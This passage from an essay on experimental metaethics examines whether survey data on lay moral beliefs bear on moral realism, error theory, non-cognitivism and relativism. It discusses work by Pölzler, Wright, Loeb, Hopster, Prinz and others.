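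Realists can avoid the objection by arguing that people's moral assumptions are correct and could be correct only if realism were true. But the assumptions may not require realism. Expressivists, who are modern non-cognitivists, say that a person who calls someone else's moral opinion mistaken is rejecting an attitude that clashes with one she endorses on reflection, and wants to change it. On that account, people can answer that one side of a dispute must be mistaken without committing themselves to realism. Some realists reply that expressivists can justify such talk only in an unnatural way, but Sinclair argues that no available sense of "natural" makes this reply work.

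### Trusting how things seem

The remaining defence relies on phenomenal conservatism, the principle that we have some reason to believe whatever seems true to us, and doesn't require realism to explain or justify anything. Richard Price argued similarly in 1758, when he asked what reason anyone could have to doubt that the misery of an innocent being is wrong, given that it appears wrong.

Pölzler and Wright associate this version with immediate rather than reflective impressions. That makes quick survey answers more relevant to it than to Brink's version, provided that participants understand the questions. But it doesn't depend on surveying other people, because an impression gives a reason first of all to the person who has it. If robbery seems objectively wrong to a student and abortion seems a matter of opinion, the student would have some reason to be a realist about robbery but not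 about abortion. Data showing that most people are pluralists would therefore support a presumption of realism about some moral issues but not others.

Some philosophers doubt that moral experience includes any impression of objectivity. Following Simon Kirchin, Sinclair says that we disapprove of deliberate cruelty and feel that the cruelty itself demands our disapproval, but that the idea of mind-independent wrongness comes only when we reflect. He borrows a comparison from Simon Blackburn, in which a woman in love feels that her fiancé's pain demands her help, as if the demand came from outside her. She can feel this even if his pain matters so much to her only because she loves him.

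Loeb attacks the principle itself. Suppose it seems to someone that the next lottery number will be even. The hunch gives her no reason at all to expect an even number, even if most people share it. Someone who believes that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, but has forgotten where she learned it, is in a better position, because her belief probably came from a reliable source such as a history book. Loeb infers that an impression gives us a reason to believe something only if we can see how the impression might be connected to the truth. Realists would then have to show how moral facts affect our impressions, which the explanatory version does not do.

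A defender of phenomenal conservatism could fairly reply that the hunch about the lottery did deserve some trust, but lost it at once because we know how lotteries work. This saves the principle, but it also means that similar knowledge of where moral impressions come from could cancel the presumption in their favour just as quickly.

Loeb also considers whether realism might gain support by fitting neatly with people's other beliefs about morality. He imagines believing of each passenger on a bus that they are not human and come from a nearby planet. The theory that Martians have commandeered the bus would unify these beliefs very well, but that would not support the theory, because he has no good reason to hold the beliefs.

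### Lay physics and lay arithmetic

Hopster thinks the weight an intuition deserves depends on its subject. Physicists pay almost no attention to what ordinary people expect of subatomic particles, and that many people once believed in witches hardly makes it more likely that witches exist. If lay intuitions about metaphysics deserve as little weight as lay intuitions about particle physics, the presumptive argument fails even if everyone is a realist.

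The comparison with physics has limits. People are bad at judging how particles behave because they never encounter them, but they can predict which way a dropped plate will fall. Impressions of moral objectivity might deserve more trust if people could perceive wrongness as they perceive plates. Hopster points out, though, that whether they can is part of what realists and anti-realists disagree about.

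Physicists could show that lay expectations about particles were wrong because they had experiments that didn't depend on those expectations. There is no agreed test of whether wrongness depends on minds, so we can't similarly show that lay impressions of objectivity are unreliable, or that they are reliable.

Arithmetic is a better comparison in one respect, because ordinary people are good at it. Almost everyone knows that seven and five make twelve and would say that anyone who disagreed was mistaken. Yet philosophers still dispute whether numbers exist independently of us, and it would be strange to settle that question by polling people who can add. Someone can be competent in a subject without knowing anything about its foundations. Similarly, people might be excellent judges of whether a father did wrong to kill his child, yet have no special insight into what makes the killing wrong.

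People in every country get the same answers to sums, and anyone who doubts an answer can check it by counting. Moral opinions vary much more, and there is no comparable way to check them. Lay people's success with numbers is therefore no evidence that they are equally good at first-order moral judgement.

### If most people are not realists

In *A Philosophical Perspective on Folk Moral Objectivism*, Pölzler concludes that lay people are not objectivists, and that findings about their beliefs suggest on the whole that morality is not objective. If the second step of the presumptive argument is sound, he is right to draw that conclusion from the findings. A realist who relied on that step when armchair evidence seemed to favour realism can't consistently abandon it just because surveys now count against realism.

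But anti-realists would gain less from the reversal than realists would lose. The non-objectivist answers are divided among relativism, subjectivism and non-cognitivism, which can't all be true of the same statement. Many participants also changed their answers from one task to the next. The data could support the negative claim that morality is not objective, but they could hardly support any particular account of what it is instead.

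People also give objectivist answers about some things. In experiments by Sousa and colleagues, most participants sided with an outsider who condemned a flagrant killing, whatever the local norms. If people's impressions deserve trust, so do these objectivist ones. Since realists need only some moral statements to be objectively true, a presumption in favour of a few cases might be enough for them. Pölzler allows in his book that the truth may lie outside the usual choice between objectivism and its denial.

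Anti-realists who agree with Loeb about the second step shouldn't use that step. Relativists have no special reason to trust a poll either. They think that a group's standards make killing wrong in that group, but not that a majority in favour of relativism makes relativism true.

A realist can accept that most people are not realists. Kahane (2013), in *Must metaethical realism make a semantic claim?*, suggests taking seriously the possibility that our talk of values is anti-realist and yet objective values exist, which is the reverse of Mackie's error theory. On this view, realism is a claim about the world, so showing that ordinary people don't talk like realists can't refute it.

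A relativist may be right that murder is wrong but mistaken about why, just as sailors predicted tides for centuries without knowing that the moon's gravity caused them.

Brink's claim that moral practice presupposes realism is also safe from surveys that ask for people's opinions, though not from evidence about their practice.

A realist who gives up on lay opinion altogether can't claim to be defending common sense. She needs a positive argument for realism as well as answers to objections, and she has to explain how people discover objective moral truths when most of them don't think there are any. Loeb thinks that, without the presumptive argument, realists have no initial advantage. He adds that they might be expected to bear the burden of proof, since they claim that something exists.

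### Beliefs with the wrong causes

Rose and Nichols recall that W. D. Ross thought anyone who departs from ordinary belief should explain how so many people came to be misled. A debunking argument does this by tracing a belief to a cause that would have produced it whether or not it was true. If such a belief is true, it is true by luck, and the person who holds it is not justified.

In the experiment with two thieves, the wish to punish seems to have been such a cause. How strongly a person wishes to punish doesn't depend on whether there are objective moral truths. Pölzler and Wright call the argument that Rose and Nichols base on this global, because it threatens both sides. If a strong wish to punish makes some people objectivists and a weak one makes others relativists, neither group has reached its view in a way that leads to the truth.

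Michael Ruse's argument is aimed only at objectivism. He thinks that evolution favoured people who regarded their duties as objective, and that it would have done so even if there were no objective duties. He concludes that we have no justification for believing that our duties are objective. He thinks there are still good reasons to reject objectivism.

Kyle Stanford's evolutionary account, which Hopster describes, explains why the belief would be about everyone's duties and not just one's own. Someone who feels that a moral demand comes from outside, and binds others as much as herself, will automatically expect others to meet it and will avoid those who don't, so cooperative people will tend to end up dealing with one another. Stanford doesn't regard his account as an error theory, because he thinks ordinary views about objectivity are too indefinite to be false. Hopster thinks it still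 removes any advantage that realists gain from the fact that morality seems objective, though it doesn't show that realism is false. In the invented example above, morality would be equally likely to seem objective whether or not realism was true, so an undecided person would learn nothing from that appearance.

Pölzler and Wright point out that much of the survey evidence contradicts the evolutionary debunkers' starting assumption that people are objectivists. If evolution had given everyone a firm belief in objective duties, we would not expect so many people to treat abortion and assisted death as matters of opinion. Debunkers could reply that evolution shaped only our response to serious harm and betrayal, but then they would have explained objectivism only about those wrongs.

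Critics can also deny that the causes are unrelated to the truth. They might say that people want to punish an act because it really is wrong. This doesn't yet answer the argument, since someone can correctly notice that stealing is wrong without noticing whether its wrongness depends on minds. The thief's age also had no bearing on the question participants answered.

A stronger reply is that a bad influence doesn't make a belief unjustified if better influences dominate. The thief's age had only a modest effect on participants' answers about disagreement, but this doesn't show that the wish to punish is a minor cause, because age also had only a modest effect on that wish. If the whole effect went through the wish to punish, a large difference in that wish could produce a large difference in belief. The experiment can't settle which causes dominate outside the laboratory, where parents,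 arguments and sometimes religious instruction also influence people.

In *The irrationality of folk metaethics*, Colebrook (2021) surveys the evidence that people hold a mix of metaethical attitudes and argues that, in people without philosophical education, these typically come from factors insensitive to the truth. Unless people can justify the attitudes in some other way, Colebrook considers them irrational and thinks that nobody should use them as evidence for or against moral realism. This would block both Pölzler's presumption against objectivity and Brink's presumption in favour of it.

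The word "typically" is hard to defend. Much of the evidence for irrelevant causes comes from experiments with religious, mortality or disgust primes, whose results are among the least secure in the field. There is better evidence that perceived agreement influences people's metaethical views, and if Ayars and Nichols are right, that influence is sometimes sensitive to the truth.

"Irrational" also seems too strong. If a woman reads the time from a clock that has stopped, she doesn't know what time it is, even if the clock happens to be right. She isn't irrational unless she had reason to suspect the clock. But for anyone who knows that it has stopped, her report is useless as evidence of the time. Colebrook may therefore be right about what philosophers should do with lay opinion even if lay people are not at fault.

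### Are philosophers better judges?

Philosophers might escape the debunking argument because they have thought about the question. Pölzler and Wright mention that philosophers also weigh considerations such as whether a theory assumes more kinds of things than it needs, and whether it fits the rest of what we know. Debunkers can reply that philosophers may be using these considerations to rationalize intuitions they already had. Several experiments have found that irrelevant factors influence philosophers' intuitions too, including the order in which they read moral cases. Their metaethical intuitions could be distorted in a similar way, but these experiments don't show that they are.

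In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 26 per cent towards anti-realism. The survey avoids some problems with lay surveys, since few philosophers would confuse "either could be right" with "both are right". But it didn't define moral realism, so respondents could have chosen it because they think only that some moral claims are true, or because they think that those claims are true whatever anyone believes.

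The figures also contrast with those of Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra, who asked philosophers and philosophy students about their everyday commitments. Less than a third of the answers about particular moral statements were objectivist. The samples and questions differed, so we can't infer that philosophers accept realism in their professional views but reject it in their everyday moral judgements.

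How much evidence the majority provides depends on how reliable philosophers are on this question. Suppose a thousand of them divided in the same proportions, and each had formed an opinion independently with a 51 per cent chance of being right. The odds in favour of realism would then be almost two million to one. If each had only a 49 per cent chance, the same vote would make the odds almost two million to one against. The size of a majority, whether of philosophers or of lay people, is therefore little help unless we know whether the voters are more likely to be right than wrong.

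Philosophers haven't reached their opinions independently either. People who think that moral questions have objective answers may also be more likely to make a career of studying them, and that alone could produce a realist majority among philosophers.

Hopster suggests that the variety in lay answers may not come merely from incompetence, since specialists in metaethics also disagree after years of reflection. As he acknowledges, this is weak evidence for lay pluralism. Disagreement among specialists doesn't show that any one person gives different answers about different issues, as a pluralist does.

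If a philosopher is a realist because morality seems objective to her, her support for realism is one more report of that appearance. A realist who cited it as expert testimony and also relied on the presumptive argument would be counting the same evidence twice. If the philosopher is a realist because of an argument, other people can examine that argument and will learn more from it than from the number of philosophers who accept it.

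## From how people talk to what moral words mean

Lay opinion about morality is better evidence about moral language than about moral facts, just as a village's belief in witches is good evidence of what the villagers mean by "witch" even if it is no evidence that witches exist. Non-cognitivism, error theory and relativism all make claims about what ordinary people are doing when they say that a killing was wrong. Hopster thinks the content of a concept has to be fairly tightly connected to the content most people take it to have. Without that connection, as Loeb argues, philosophers who claim to analyse the concept have changed the subject.

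Inferring what words mean from survey data requires a premise about what gives words their meaning. In *An empirical argument against moral non-cognitivism*, Pölzler and Wright (2020) assume that speakers' dispositions to apply or withhold a word fix its meaning, a view they attribute to Frank Jackson among others. On this view, if competent speakers would never call an accidental killing "murder", then "murder" doesn't cover accidents, and no discovery about killings could show that it does.

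### Is "wrong" like "water"?

Words for natural substances are the standard counterexample to the idea that speakers' beliefs settle what a word refers to. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. A traveller from Earth in 1750 would have called it "water", and nobody then knew enough chemistry to correct her. Putnam thought she would still have been mistaken, because "water" already referred to H2O. If "wrong" works in the same way, as some realists think, a speaker's opinion that wrongness depends on culture has no more authority than a medieval opinion that water is an element.

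Pölzler and Wright doubt the comparison because nobody can point to a sample of wrongness as one can point to a glass of water. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons object to it by imagining another planet. Suppose that our word "good" tracks whatever makes people happy, while the planet's inhabitants also use "good" to praise and recommend, but their word tracks obedience to certain rules. If "good" worked like "water", a visitor from Earth who called a broken promise good and a local who denied it would be talking past each other. Horgan and Timmons think that the two would plainly disagree, and take this to support non-cognitivism. In *Good on Twin Earth* (2014), Sayre-McCord, who believes that moral statements can be true, calls the argument a serious challenge but mistaken. Khoo and Knobe's experiments give his view some support, since participants thought that two people could disagree about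 a stabbing without either being incorrect. Disagreement between two speakers may therefore not show that their words have the same meaning.

Putnam's argument also depends on people's judgements, because readers have to agree that the traveller was mistaken. So even if "wrong" works like "water", the way to find out might be to ask speakers what they would say if they learned more. Prinz (2015), in *Naturalizing Metaethics*, tried this with undergraduates. They imagined scientists discovering that the things people call immoral are of two kinds. They could answer that the word was misleading and two words might be better, or that one word was fine because we react to both kinds in the same way. Other versions asked about "beetle", "tuberculosis", "red" and "humorous".

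Seventy-five per cent kept the single word for "immoral", the same as for "red", compared with 90 per cent for "humorous", 45 per cent for "tuberculosis" and 35 per cent for "beetle". Prinz concludes that people treat immorality more like a colour than a disease, and would give up the belief that it is objective but keep the word.

This is suggestive, but the options don't quite match the theories. Prinz treats choosing to split the word as close to an error theory, but if doctors found that tuberculosis was two diseases, nobody would conclude that the patients had been well. A realist might also keep the word "immoral" because she already thinks cruelty and dishonesty are two kinds of wrong.

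Prinz suggests also testing whether people defer to others about what is immoral. Putnam thought that ordinary speakers can use "gold" without being able to recognize gold because they leave the difficult cases to experts. Prinz suspects that people are less willing to do this with "immoral", but says that nobody has studied the question intensively. If he is right, the comparison with water is much less appealing, because deference helps to explain how a word can refer to something its users know little about.

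### The first premise of error theory

Mackie's error theory claims that moral statements attribute a property that is both objective and action-guiding, and that nothing has such a property. Surveys can't test whether anything has this property, but evidence of lay relativism counts against Mackie's claim about what moral statements mean. If people who condemn a man for smothering his neighbour mean only that he broke their town's standards, they make no mistake even if there are no objective values. Evidence that people have no definite view is also a problem for Mackie, because the error he attributes to them requires a commitment to objective values.

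Hopster calls this evidence tentative, partly because the experiments he reviewed had not asked whether people mean to refer to properties that are both objective and action-guiding. Even a majority of objectivists would not be enough for error theorists, who also need objectivity to be essential to what moral words mean. Most people once thought that whales were fish, and they went on talking about whales after they learned otherwise. But magic is essential to the idea of a witch, so someone who says that witches exist, and means only women who sell herbs, has changed the subject. Kalf, who defends error theory in a doctoral thesis, holds that moral statements carry a "non-negotiable" commitment of this sort.

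Some of the evidence suggests that people can make moral judgements without believing that morality is objective. Nichols's participants who denied that there was an objective fact about hitting people still distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Prinz adds that objectivism's links with religion and public agreement are what we would expect if it were an extra belief that people learn and can drop. An error theorist can reply that people often misdescribe their own commitments, as when a gambler says that every spin of the roulette wheel is independent but still bets on red because of a run of black.

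Kalf thinks that the usual strategy, which treats the commitment as part of the concept, is highly problematic. He recommends looking instead for a metaphysical entailment, like the one from "There is water in the glass" to "There is hydrogen in the glass", which holds whatever the speaker knows about chemistry. Surveys of what people think they mean could not refute the claim that moral statements have such an entailment, but error theorists would need some other way to show that they do.

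Even if lay relativism refuted error theory, it would not establish robust realism. The townspeople's verdict would be true only because of the town's standards, and it would have been false if the town had approved of the killing. Mackie could still be right that there are no objective values. Prinz writes that the evidence favours moral realism, but he means only minimal realism.

If there are no objective moral facts, pluralism would have a stranger consequence, which is that people would be wrong about the moral judgements they are surest of but might be right about the ones they argue over. Suppose statements about robbery aim at objective facts and statements about abortion don't. "Robbing a bank is wrong" would then be untrue, because the facts it aims at don't exist, while "Early abortion is permissible" could be true by the speaker's standards.

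### Testing non-cognitivism

Pölzler and Wright think that non-cognitivism also makes a prediction about ordinary speakers. If it is correct, competent speakers who have reflected on the question should judge that moral sentences aren't meant to represent how things are. The requirements of competence and reflection are concessions to Kauppinen and other critics of surveys. Pölzler and Wright tested the prediction on the same 117 people who took part in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*.

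Before the truth task, these participants read a short lesson explaining that truth-apt sentences express beliefs about facts, including facts about what individuals or cultures think, while other sentences express only feelings, intentions, emotions or attitudes. They then had to pick out the correct statements about this distinction, which 81 per cent did at the first attempt. They also had to sort ten non-moral sentences, which only 33 per cent did without a mistake. Those who made mistakes read the lesson again and tried again.

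In Pölzler and Wright's study, 73 per cent of participants said that moral sentences in general are truth-apt. When participants considered particular sentences that they regarded as moral, they called them truth-apt 76 per cent of the time, ranging from 62 per cent for the golden rule to 86 per cent for the claim that a world with equal wealth is more just. The researchers then excluded everyone who had failed a check twice or given a confused explanation. Among the 62 who remained, the figures were 79 per cent for moral sentences in general and 78 per cent for particular ones, so better understanding didn't seem to make people non-cognitivists.

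The sorting exercise may have taught participants to rely on grammar, however. All the sentences that counted as not truth-apt were commands or exclamations, such as "Don't run in the street" and "Yikes!", and all the truth-apt ones were ordinary statements, such as "My pencil is sharp." Someone who sorted by grammar alone would have made no mistakes, and would then have called every moral sentence truth-apt, because moral sentences have the grammar of statements. Non-cognitivists accept that moral sentences have this grammar, but deny that it reveals what the sentences do. About a quarter of the answers classed moral sentences as not truth-apt, so not everyone can have relied on grammar, but the exercise may have inflated the majority.

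Non-cognitivists can also question what participants meant by "true". On a deflationary theory of truth, saying that it is true that cruelty is wrong only affirms that cruelty is wrong. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard can therefore call moral sentences true while denying that they represent moral facts. Participants who used "true" in this way could have chosen "truth-apt" even if they were non-cognitivists.

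Pölzler and Wright reply that only one of the 86 people who called moral sentences truth-apt in general gave an explanation that suggested deflationism or objected to the lesson's account of truth. Of the rest, 54 wrote that such sentences state facts, express beliefs or say how things are. But the lesson had just used nearly the same phrases, which weakens this evidence. A deflationist can also treat "fact" and "represent" as she treats "true", so that "it is a fact that cruelty is wrong" says no more than "cruelty is wrong".

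Pölzler and Wright think that this extended deflationism departs too far from ordinary usage. People say that a thermometer represents the temperature, though it can't affirm anything, and they affirm that Sherlock Holmes took cocaine without supposing that this represents reality. These examples show only that people sometimes distinguish representing from affirming, not that they do so when they talk about cruelty. Pölzler and Wright also make the fair objection that if non-cognitivists can reinterpret every word a participant might use, no evidence could count against them.

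Direct tests for deflationism didn't settle the matter either. Pölzler and Wright's question about truth confused participants. In their second test, people gave similar answers whether they judged a moral claim or judged whether the sentence expressing it was true, but they would do so on either theory. The study therefore counts more against the older non-cognitivism, on which moral sentences are not true or false in any sense, than against Blackburn's.

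Prinz looks for evidence in what people say about morality unprompted. He notes that in every language he knows of, people express moral judgements in declarative sentences, not as commands or exclamations. He also cites a 2011 study in which Olasov searched collections of speech and writing for words that often accompany persuasion, such as "let's". If moral talk were a way of directing people, moral terms should have appeared alongside these words more often than usual, but in 17 of 19 kinds of text they did so less often.

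Prinz's own search is less convincing. In 2013 Google returned 32,000 results for "truly immoral" and 4,920 for "truly triangular", although "triangular" was the more common word. Prinz takes "truly" to signal a claim about the world, but the word often only adds emphasis, and people seldom need to emphasise that something is triangular. "Truly disgusting" or "truly sorry" would have been a better comparison.

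Wilhelm, in *Conceptualizing Metaethics*, denies that non-cognitivists should expect moral talk to look like commands. He builds on Charles Stevenson's idea that someone who calls a thing good expresses an attitude and urges others to share it. Wilhelm suggests, admittedly as speculation, that because people dislike being manipulated, speakers may disguise this pressure as a statement, which carries more authority. That would also explain why Olasov found so few persuasive words near moral ones, but a theory that fits moral talk whether or not it looks like commands needs some independent support. Researchers could test whether people turn to moral language after an open request has failed.

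### If people mean different things

Perhaps no single theory describes all moral talk. In *Indeterminacy and variability in meta-ethics*, Gill argues that mid-twentieth-century philosophers had little reason to assume that ordinary discourse was uniform and determinate enough to prove either cognitivists or non-cognitivists right. His *Meta-ethical variability, incoherence, and error* discusses the possibility that each side describes some parts of moral thought correctly, with no principled reason to treat either part as more basic. This might explain why the dispute has lasted so long, and van Gorkum notes that some philosophers have given its persistence as one reason to abandon the idea that moral discourse is uniform.

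Pölzler and Wright argue that their results count against variation of this kind, because at most 38 per cent of participants judged any given sentence not to be truth-apt. This is evidence against the view that some sentences are non-cognitive for nearly everyone, but much weaker evidence against variation between speakers, since the figure would be the same if 38 per cent of people used a sentence non-cognitively.

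*Problems for Michael Gill's semantic pluralism*, a student thesis, examines the worry that if moral words did vary in meaning, some moral agreements and disagreements would be merely apparent. Suppose that by "wrong" Ann means "objectively wrong" and Ben means "against our standards". When Ann calls abortion wrong and Ben denies it, both could be right. When they both call robbery wrong, they are using the same word to make different claims. The problem can also arise for a single speaker. If someone is an objectivist about robbery and a relativist about abortion, it is hard to say what she means by "wrong" in "Robbery and abortion are both wrong."

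The thesis traces these results to the assumption that people's metaethical commitments are part of what their moral words mean. Gill's critics can reject this assumption. Two people who disagree about whether water is an element can still mean the same thing by "water", and a believer who thinks God makes murder wrong seems to mean the same thing by "wrong" as her atheist neighbour. If metaethical beliefs are beliefs about wrongness and not part of the word's meaning, surveys can show that people are pluralists without showing that their moral words are ambiguous.

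Loeb suspects that at least some people use moral words in a way that commits them both to there being objective moral facts and to there being none. If neither commitment can be dismissed as a mistake, then "wrong" is like "round square", and nothing could fit the description. Loeb would infer from this discovery about language that there are no moral facts. Mackie thought that the world happened to lack the property moral words describe, whereas on Loeb's view the description contradicts itself.

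Disagreement between speakers isn't enough to show that moral language is incoherent. The British and the Americans mean different games by "football", but the word isn't incoherent. Loeb needs the same person to have both commitments about the same statement, with no way of dropping one. Mixed survey answers might be evidence of this, but at least some of them come from trouble with the questions. Pölzler and Wright expected incoherence to produce a roughly even split between "truth-apt" and "not truth-apt", but they didn't find one. That is a poor test, because someone with both commitments may still lean towards one answer when she can give only one.

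Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Moral Semantics and Empirical Enquiry*, questions whether ordinary usage matters as much as Loeb thinks. Suppose you wonder whether God exists, meaning an all-powerful creator, and careful surveys show that most people now use "God" to mean love and mystery. You would have to reword your question, but the surveys would neither answer it nor show that it was confused. Sayre-McCord thinks the same holds if most people turn out to use "immoral" for whatever breaks the social rules. Metaethicists want to explain what people do when they are genuinely engaged in moral thought, and some people who use moral words may not be engaged in it. The data Loeb imagines might then show only that fewer people think morally than we assumed.

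A philosopher could abuse this reply by excluding anyone whose usage didn't fit a favourite theory. Sayre-McCord answers that cognitivists and non-cognitivists largely agree about the central cases of moral talk, so neither side can choose its own evidence. But objectivists and relativists agree less about which cases are central. If one side starts from slavery and the other from abortion, they will collect different data. Sayre-McCord also concedes that if few other people share our question, it is less likely to be as important as we thought and more likely to be confused.

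### Two kinds of relativist meaning

Relativists about moral language try to explain why people's answers vary while holding that moral words have one meaning for everybody. Khoo and Knobe's results suggested that "wrong" might depend on the relevant standards, and Beebe distinguishes two ways it could. He thinks it works like "I", so that speakers with different standards make different claims. Alternatively, it could work like "winter month". People in Oslo and Sydney who call January a winter month make the same claim, but it is true in Oslo and false in Sydney.

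Asking people about agreement might separate these theories better than asking whether two opponents can both be right, which both theories allow. Suppose an American and a member of a remote tribe both say that a stabbing was wrong. They have said the same thing if "wrong" works like "winter month", but if it works like "I", they may have made different claims, just as two people who each say "I'm hungry" haven't agreed about anything.

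Neither theory fits the evidence on flagrant wrongs well. When Sousa and colleagues used clearer stories, most participants sided only with the American who condemned the act, even when the person who disagreed belonged to a remote tribe. If "wrong" depends on each speaker's standards, those participants misused the word. Beebe could say that they assumed the tribe shared the standard, but they had read that the tribe member thought the act was not wrong.

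### Prinz's larger claim

Prinz thinks that experiments could eventually settle the old disputes in metaethics. He asks in turn whether moral judgements involve emotion, whether they can be true or false, whether any are true, and whether their truth depends on our responses and varies between people. His answers amount to relativism. On his theory, someone who calls an act wrong expresses a feeling and attributes to the act the property of causing such feelings.

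As evidence that emotion plays a role in moral judgement, Prinz cites experiments in which a bitter drink made people's moral judgements harsher, and a small survey of his own. Twenty students read about Frank, who says that smoking marijuana is wrong but feels no anger or disgust when his friends smoke, and no shame when he does. Nearly 90 per cent thought that Frank really considered it acceptable. In *Metaethics and emotions research* (2006), which answers an earlier version of the argument, Jones objects to studies that used hypnosis to induce disgust. She argues that people who condemn an act only because of the hypnosis count as making a moral judgement only if they would withdraw it on learning the cause. Wilhelm points out that surveys like the one about Frank reveal our concept of a moral judgement, not what moral judgements are.

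The step to relativism is harder to defend. Prinz observes that people condemn theft, insults, indecent exposure and harmless incest, and finds nothing that all these acts share except that people condemn them. He infers that our responses make acts wrong. But stars have a common nature even though people once called planets and meteors "stars" too. A realist can likewise say that wrong acts have a common nature and that some of the acts people condemn aren't wrong.

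Prinz anticipates this kind of reply and cites an experiment by Murphy and others in which people could reconsider their condemnation of harmless incest and cannibalism. Four in five did not change their minds, so they probably had not just answered in haste. But a realist thinks most people can be wrong about morality even after reflection. To rule that out, Prinz needs the premise that people's settled responses determine what is wrong, and no survey of those responses can establish that premise.
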